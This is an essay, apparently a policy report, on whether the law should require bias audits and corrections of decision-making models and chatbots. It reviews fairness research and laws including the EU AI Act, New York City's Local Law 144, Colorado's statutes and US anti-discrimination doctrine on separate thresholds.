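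Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's input features and adjusted its training settings. It counted an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's, and it found several such alternatives with less disparity. Upstart rejected this approach, saying it would make the model unacceptably less accurate. The process took almost two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

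The disagreement was about what "equally accurate" means. A difference too small to measure reliably can still cost money. If a lender issues $1 billion in loans and an extra 0.5% is never repaid, it loses $5 million. In *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of fairness programmes in lending, a few participants described comparing thousands of models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1% to 2% of the best. Others searched much less thoroughly, and participants complained that regulators had given them no precise standard. A legal duty to search for fairer models would therefore have to state how much lost performance a company must accept, or leave a court to decide.

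### The limits of searching

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines three excuses a company might give for not finding a better model.

One excuse is that different base rates make a gap in acceptance rates unavoidable. In the invented bank data, the best possible model with equal acceptance rates is 85% accurate, so a bank whose model is only 80% accurate can't blame base rates for its gap. The model in the example was 86% accurate and had a 30-point gap, but in theory it could have had the same accuracy with a 2-point gap. Choosing those decisions would require already knowing who would repay, so the calculation rebuts the excuse but doesn't give the bank a better model.

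The amount of computing needed is also a poor excuse for not searching for a less discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model that comes very close, and the law could reasonably require it to do so.

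The third excuse, hindsight, is more convincing. A claimant who sees the company's data can build a model that has high accuracy and no gap on those records but fails on new applicants. Testing on held-back data would normally reveal this, but in court both sides have already seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must judge whether an alternative is likely to work on new people, partly by checking that it isn't much more complex than the original.

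They also tried a simple search on the Adult and German Credit datasets. They retrained each type of model 10,000 times with small random changes, drew up to 100 of the resulting models, and picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on held-back data. On a separate test set from Adult, this cut the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees but only about 1 point or less for random forests. The random forests also became slightly better at their task, while logistic regression became slightly worse. On German Credit, where the gap was already tiny, the search did not reduce it significantly.

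The search also often missed the fairest model. With random forests, the model that looked fairest on the held-back data was the fairest on the test data in fewer than 40% of runs. A company searching in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory, so punishing every such rejection would be unfair.

The low cost of correction therefore supports requiring companies to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model and use what they find. To judge when it may stop searching, a company can use the method in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which estimates the most that further searching is likely to gain. In the paper's tests, on small public datasets, models differed widely in disparity but little in accuracy. But low cost is not a reason to remove disparity that remains after a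 good search, because removing it would reduce accuracy.

### The argument from harm

Some gaps are worth closing even when doing so is expensive or reduces performance. The case for closing a gap is stronger when the harm is severe or irreversible, when it affects many people, and when those people cannot notice or contest it.

A biased model does more harm when it assesses more people. Suppose a lender's model assesses 1,000,000 applicants a year, 20% of them from one group, and bias lowers that group's acceptance rate by 2 percentage points. Each year, 4,000 people would miss out on a loan. A loan officer with the same bias who handled 1,000 applications would affect four. Errors caused by correction also increase with scale. If closing the gap lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point, the model would make 10,000 more wrong decisions a year, although some would favour the applicant. An argument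 for mandatory correction based on harm must therefore also count the harm from lost accuracy.

People can rarely notice this kind of bias themselves, because each person sees only one decision. US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit, but a reason such as low income doesn't show that the model refuses one group more often. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain.

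Sometimes people don't know there has been a decision about them. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite case of an international student struggling with courses in his third language. The college's system predicts that he will succeed, so he appears on no adviser's list. An adviser first learns of him when he fails to register for the next term, and the student never learns that a model's prediction excluded him from help.

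The sensitive settings differ on these points:

| Setting | Possible harm | Can anyone reverse it? | Will the person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A lost job | Partly, unless other employers use the same model | They see a rejection, but not how others fared |
| Credit | A refused or overpriced loan | Partly, by borrowing elsewhere | They see the decision and some reasons |
| Health | Missed treatment | Often not | Often not, if nobody offers the treatment |
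| Welfare | Lost income or an intrusive investigation | Officials can repay money but can't undo the intrusion | Usually, but not why the system chose them |
| Policing | A search, arrest or detention | Nobody can give back time in custody | Yes, but they may never see the score |

Requiring correction despite a loss of accuracy is most justified in health, welfare and policing, where mistakes are hardest to undo. But in these fields it's also hard to know which kind of mistake matters most. A correction that makes a cancer model miss more cases overall could do more harm than the gap it closes. If no correction gives an acceptable result, the law should allow the option to stop using the model. Black, Koepke and colleagues similarly argue that making a fundamentally flawed system slightly fairer shouldn't excuse its use.

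### The argument from uncertainty

Cheap corrections sometimes fail without anyone noticing. Balancing the résumé data appeared to reverse a bias against older applicants, but the bias was still there. Amsterdam's reweighted model passed its test, then developed a new bias in live use. A developer therefore can't know whether a standard correction has worked without measuring the result.

Uncertainty about whether a model is biased is a reason to audit it, whether or not it has been corrected. It gives little guidance on which gaps to close, and it depends on the argument from harm, because uncertainty about a film-recommendation program matters little. It also justifies an audit only if the audit can detect the bias. If the auditors accept past medical spending as the measure of need, they may become confident that a biased model is fair.

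### Direct human interaction

A hospital doctor who sees a model's score may notice that it doesn't fit the patient, but no professional checks a chatbot's answer before the user reads it. If a chatbot advises a woman with chest pain to rest and would have sent a man with the same symptoms to hospital, she sees only her own answer and may act on it at once.

Doctors and caseworkers are imperfect safeguards, since they also see one case at a time and have their own biases. But they can ask another question or refuse to follow the score. Direct interaction with a system, without a professional in between, is therefore a reason to test it more strictly when the subject is sensitive.

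I don't think an audit should be mandatory for every chatbot. A shop's chatbot that gives opening hours can offend someone or misunderstand a dialect, and the shop should fix this, but a full audit would cost far more than the likely harm justifies. A chatbot that advises people on benefits, screens job applicants or assesses symptoms should have to pass an audit, even if few of its conversations go wrong.

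General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because people ask them for medical advice even though their developers may not have designed them to give it. If 10 million users each ask one health question a month and bias makes 0.1% of the answers worse, 10,000 people a month get worse advice. The developer of a chatbot this widely used should have to audit its most common sensitive uses. A clinic that builds its own service on the same chatbot could rely on that audit for the basic model and test only how it performs with the clinic's own instructions and patients. Regulators would have to choose how many users a chatbot must have before an audit is mandatory, and any number will be somewhat arbitrary.

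### Objections to a mandatory rule

Mandatory audits would burden a start-up more than a large bank, which can spread the price over millions of decisions. Small organizations may also have too little data for a useful audit. An auditor needs about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 30% and 28%. An employer with 1,000 applicants a year would learn almost nothing about a gap of that size, however much it spent.

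The duty to audit should fall on whoever has the data. A company that sells a screening program to 500 small employers can audit it once using data on all their applicants, leaving each employer to check its own settings. Black, Koepke and colleagues would also make the required effort depend on the company's resources and the size of the disparity. But small companies should not be completely exempt, because a small developer can sell a model that assesses a great many people.

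If a diagnostic model would prevent 10 deaths a month, holding it back for a three-month audit would lead to 30 preventable deaths. An audit should therefore compare the model with what people would get without it, which may be a slower and more biased human decision. Where the benefits are large, a regulator could allow a limited release with close monitoring and use it to collect the missing evidence. Searching for less biased alternatives during development also avoids some of the delay, because the developer is already training and comparing models then. A limited release is harder to justify for policing or welfare investigations, where it can still seriously harm the people included.

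A mandatory audit could give false reassurance, because a company could pass a poor one and then use the certificate to dismiss complaints. The college study showed how measured gaps can narrow while more struggling students go without help. A company can also train many models and report the one that looks fairest on the test data by chance, which researchers call D-hacking. Retesting the chosen model on fresh data exposes this. The law should treat a passed audit as evidence only about the groups and uses it covered, and leave people free to sue if they find bias the audit missed. Even so, a mandatory audit that is too easy to pass could be worse than none, because it may discourage people from looking further.

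Bias audits can put people's privacy at risk. An organization can't compare racial groups without knowing or guessing people's race, and that information could leak, or someone could use it to discriminate. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) note in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* that some bias corrections also make it easier for an attacker to work out whose records trained a model, and that a common privacy technique can make models less accurate for minorities.

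Auditors can reduce the privacy risk by collecting protected attributes from a sample of volunteers and keeping that information separate from the data that decision-makers see. But volunteers may differ from everyone else, and guessing race from names and addresses instead introduces errors. These methods reduce the privacy risk without removing it, which is another reason to limit audits to uses where bias could do real harm.

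Some people think that changing decisions to help one group discriminates against another. The US Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion doesn't stop workers from suing, according to *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026). An employer afraid of being sued might aim for equal numbers across groups even when its original test was sound.

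Black, Koepke and colleagues reply that choosing between models doesn't mean deciding any applicant's case by race. The developer looks at each model's effect on groups, picks one, and applies it to everyone in the same way. They contrast this with the college admissions policies that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023, which used race in decisions about individuals. Black, Raghavan and Barocas cite a further argument from the legal scholar Pauline Kim that nobody has a right to the particular model that would have accepted them, so a person who loses out when the employer picks an equally accurate one hasn't lost anything they were owed.

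These replies work well for a search among equally accurate models but less well for separate thresholds, because an applicant could be refused with a score high enough for approval in another group. Black, Koepke and colleagues accept that training a model to equalize selection rates may also raise legal problems.

Even race-neutral choices are now being challenged in court. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports on a dispute in Montgomery County, Maryland, where students from richer schools need higher test scores to enter a lottery for selective programmes. The policy doesn't mention race, but parents say the district designed it to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian American ones. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students still made up at least as large a share of those admitted as of those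 who applied. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the parents must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. A ruling for the parents could expose public bodies to similar claims if they choose a model partly because of how it affects different racial groups.

Ignoring group membership doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) found that one lender earned less on loans to Black borrowers than to other racial groups, and less on loans to men than to women, which suggests that its pricing favoured Black borrowers and men. Adding race and gender to the model would correct its risk estimates but break fair-lending law. This correction would also raise prices for Black borrowers, so people who support group-aware corrections because they expect them to help disadvantaged groups would have to decide whether they still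 support them in such cases.

The objection is much weaker against audits. Measuring a model's results by group doesn't change any decisions, and it can reveal discrimination against any group, including the majority.

### Three kinds of rule

A law could cover all systems, only listed uses, or only systems with a measured disparity.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All systems | It covers harmful uses that nobody foresaw | The developer of a spam filter has to do the same work as the developer of a parole score |
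| Listed uses | Developers know in advance whether it applies | It misses uses that nobody put on the list |
| Measured disparity | It directs effort to the largest gaps | Someone has to measure the gap before the rule can apply |

Under a rule that covered all systems, most of the effort would go to systems where little is at stake. The rule would also require many more competent auditors, and a shortage would probably lead to superficial audits of the systems that matter most.

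Requiring correction and an audit only when a disparity has been measured would give companies a reason not to measure. Such a rule would also miss bias hidden by a bad label, as in the health-care algorithm, and small organizations would often trigger it by chance.

A list of uses is a better starting point, and the EU's AI Act takes this approach. Distinguishing between uses has some public support. Bosri and colleagues asked 777 US adults about medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages, and found that the balance people preferred between fairness, accuracy and privacy depended heavily on the setting. In three of the four settings, respondents preferred a human decision to an automated one, so many of them might want stricter limits than an audit. A list can still leave out something important, such as property-tax assessment, and regulators would need to update it as people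 find new uses for chatbots.

The most defensible rule would require an audit before release when a model is intended for a listed use, or when a very large number of people rely on a general-purpose chatbot for such a use. If the audit found a disparity larger than chance could easily explain, the company would have to search for a less biased model and adopt one that performed about as well. If the company found no such model, the size and reversibility of the harm would determine whether it had to accept lower accuracy, could release the model as it was, or had to withdraw it. Companies and regulators will disagree most about this last decision, so they should agree on the criteria before anyone sees the results.

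## What does the law require, and have the requirements worked?

Laws on biased models impose three main duties, which are to test, to correct and to disclose. If an employer's program selects 30% of men and 22% of women for interview, the employer has to measure those rates under the first duty and close the gap or justify it under the second. Under the third, it has to tell applicants, regulators or the public about the program. Few laws impose all three duties, and as of December 2026 the broadest one doesn't apply yet.

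| Law | Test for bias | Correct it | Disclose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly to customers and regulators | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| New York City, hiring tools | Yes, every year | No | Yes, to candidates and the public | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Yes | Yes | Yes | The state replaced it before it took effect |
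| Colorado, 2026 law | No | Only errors in a person's own data | Yes, to the people affected | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, employment | No | Yes, discriminatory use is illegal | Yes, that the employer uses AI | In force since January 2026 |
| California, employment | No, but testing can help in court | Yes, discriminatory use is illegal | From January 2027, under privacy rules | In force since October 2025 |

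### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, education, welfare and policing. Article 10 requires the data used to build these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which might have caught the fault in the US health-care algorithm.

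Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. It doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups, so one developer could equalize recall, another could equalize selection rates, and each could decide how large a gap to leave. For most of the high-risk uses the act lists, developers certify their own compliance, so the act doesn't guarantee an independent audit.

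Article 10 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Lawmakers explained that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply and the national bodies meant to check compliance were behind schedule.

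Some systems will be exempt for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a company lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying with Article 10. The exemption might discourage a company from redesigning a biased model, since a significant redesign would trigger all the duties at once.

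A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about loans or symptoms. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document any methods they used to find biases in their training data. Since August 2026, they have also had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Neither duty requires developers to ensure that the chatbot treats its users equally well.

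### Permission to use sensitive data in Europe

EU data protection law generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies, even to compare a model's results between groups. This restriction doesn't cover sex or age, so comparing results by either is legally easier.

The AI Act originally made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendments added, extends it to organizations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of all other AI. An organization may process sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and it meets six conditions:

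- It couldn't do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- It allows only authorized people to see the data, and documents their access.
- It doesn't let any other party receive or access the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
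- It records why it needed sensitive data.

The European Commission proposed loosening the standard to "necessary". In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter standard (National Law Review, 2026), and the Parliament and the member states restored it.

These conditions protect people's privacy, but two of them could hinder an audit. If no other party may access the data, an outside auditor might have to write the tests and let the company run them. A company that deletes the data after a correction will need to collect more data to check whether the bias has returned or reversed, as it did in Amsterdam's live pilot.

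For everyone except developers of high-risk systems, Article 4a permits looking for bias but states that it creates no obligation to do so. For instance, a city that scores applications for business permits may now be able to check its model for ethnic bias, but this article doesn't require it to.

### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates or decide promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

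The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is based on the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores people, the share that scores above the median.

An impact ratio based on the median score can fail to show a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25.

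In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Most reported results that satisfied the four-fifths rule. However, many applicants hadn't given their sex or race, and when the researchers allowed for these people, they found that the tools could often fail the rule.

In a hypothetical case, a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 52 of 200 women, so the impact ratio is 0.87. That ratio excludes another 100 applicants who don't state their sex, 20 of whom the tool selects. If half of the 100 are women and all 20 selected are men, the true selection rates are 32% for men and 20.8% for women, and the ratio is 0.65.

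The audits also leave out age and disability, and they don't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool could therefore select women and men at equal rates and still reject a much larger share of the qualified women than of the qualified men.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law requires testing and disclosure, but not correction. This falls short of a full bias audit, because no result can delay or change the tool's use.

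### Few published audits and weak enforcement

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024).

Most of the other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer could therefore need an audit for a program that another can use without one. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the output, so they can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

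The published results are probably better than those of the typical tool. Across 13 distinct reports, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but an employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private, because it could help a rejected candidate to sue. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suggesting that lawyers may advise employers that breaking the law is the smaller risk. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

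Enforcement has also been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, but candidates rarely know whether a tool assessed them or whether the law covers it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

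The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

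This record is strong evidence against letting employers decide whether a law covers them and relying on complaints to enforce it. It is weaker evidence against mandatory audits, because so few employers published one. It also can't show whether hiring became fairer, because nobody measured the tools' results before the law and the employers who publish are probably unusual. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

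### Colorado's retreat from a duty to correct

Colorado's 2024 law would have gone much further. It would have required developers and users of AI to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other essentials. Users would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it that May. Nobody ever had to comply, so there is no evidence on whether it would have reduced bias.

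The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. A company must tell people if an automated tool will materially influence such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then correct factual errors in their data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules.

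These rights help with individual mistakes but not with bias against a group. A woman rejected by the interview program could correct a wrong graduation date and ask a recruiter to review her application again. But she wouldn't learn that the program selects men more often than women, and the right to correct data doesn't cover the program's scores.

The new law also exempts several uses where bias could do serious harm. Most health-care providers need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology. Fraud prevention is exempt. A chatbot that gives people information or recommendations is also exempt if it is not marketed or intended for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A developer can therefore avoid the rules for a general-purpose chatbot partly through its terms of use, even if people do ask it for help with such decisions.

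Supporters of replacing Colorado's 2024 AI law argued that it was too burdensome. Governor Jared Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Republican leader in the state senate told CBS News that the law had driven some technology businesses away (*Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*, 2026).

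The state also faced a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April 2026 to block the 2024 law. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case, arguing that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The objection to the exemption is the stronger of the two, because the exemption could have allowed companies to treat people differently by race. The broader argument would threaten much more than Colorado's law, since federal employment law has banned unjustified disparate impact since 1991. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the court paused enforcement because the legislature was likely to replace the law, and did not decide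 either point.

Opponents of the change objected to losing the duties to test and correct. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticizes the removal of "important safety and testing requirements" and notes that many likely users of automated decisions are exempt.

But the replacement had support from both business and civil rights groups. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists the state's technology association and its branch of the American Civil Liberties Union among the supporting witnesses. Consumer Reports and the state chamber of commerce both asked for amendments. Some supporters may have seen the bill as the best they could get.

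The replacement still lets people sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. Courts must divide liability between the developer and the company using the tool according to each one's fault, and contracts can't shift this liability from one to the other. This gives both companies a reason to test the tool for bias, but a person who sues has to find evidence that the 2024 law would have required the companies to look for.

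### Illinois and California

Illinois took the opposite approach to New York City by banning discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions without requiring an audit. Since January 2026, when the ban took effect, employers have also had to tell workers when they use AI in these decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects even if the employer didn't intend them, and employers may not use postal codes as a stand-in for a protected attribute such as race. But because employers don't have to audit their systems, they can break the law without knowing it.

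California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, also make it illegal to use an automated system that discriminates. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, which could help a claimant or an auditor reconstruct what happened. If someone sues, the court can consider whether and how well the employer tested for bias, and how it responded to the results. The rules therefore give employers a reason to test without requiring it, though a cautious employer might fear that testing would create evidence against it.

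California's privacy rules add disclosure duties. Morrison Foerster (2026) compares them to Colorado's new law because both require notifying people before or when they encounter the tool. In September 2026 California also passed laws on who may audit AI. These could make audits more trustworthy, but they don't require anyone to audit for bias.

### Less federal enforcement in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal employment regulator, then told its staff to close workers' complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules for organizations it funds. The department's June 2026 opinion against the federal hiring guidelines, and the regulator's proposal to rescind them, continued this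 policy.

A presidential order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let a nationwide claim proceed that screening software from Workday discriminates against applicants over 40. But private claimants have to find the bias and pay for the case themselves, so the change in federal policy matters most for biases that no single applicant can detect.

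### Why separate thresholds may be illegal

The law may bar a company that finds a gap between groups from using the cheapest correction, which is to set a separate decision threshold for each group. Separate thresholds matched or beat every other method tested in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, but setting thresholds by race or sex is almost certainly illegal in US hiring.

In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, ranked each applicant's test score only against scores from the same racial group. A Black applicant and a white applicant with different scores could therefore receive the same rank. Congress banned this practice in 1991. Employers may not adjust the scores on employment tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

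A model that scores job applicants probably counts as such a test. Suppose an employer closes the gap in the interview program by setting the threshold at 70 for men and 65 for women. A man who scores 68 is rejected, while a woman who scores 66 gets an interview. He needs no statistics, because he can point to the two thresholds as proof of different treatment.

Federal credit law similarly forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex, and lenders generally may not ask about either except on mortgage applications. Many lenders therefore test for racial gaps by guessing race from names and addresses. These guesses are too unreliable to set an individual's threshold, even if the law allowed it.

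The US Constitution also requires public bodies to have an exceptionally strong justification for treating people differently by race. So Johnson County, Kansas, would probably struggle in court to defend race-specific thresholds for its mental-health outreach, even though they barely reduced precision.

The law is less strict about sex in some settings. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a man's complaint that COMPAS, the reoffending score, used his sex, partly because this made the score more accurate. European law doesn't clearly allow separate thresholds. In 1995 the European Court of Justice ruled against a policy in Bremen, Germany, that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. A fixed lower threshold for women would probably face the same objection.

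The timing of a correction can also matter. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, Connecticut, for throwing out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black candidates. An employer that changes results after seeing who passed needs strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. Correcting a model during development is safer because no candidate has received a result yet.

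US companies therefore have more legal freedom to choose a better label, improve the features or search for a less discriminatory model. Reweighting, which uses group membership only in training, falls in between, and US courts haven't settled whether it is legal.

These restrictions can make correction reduce accuracy more, because separate thresholds for each group are, in theory, the most accurate way to reach demographic parity. A company that can't use them may have to accept a larger loss of accuracy or leave more of the gap in place.
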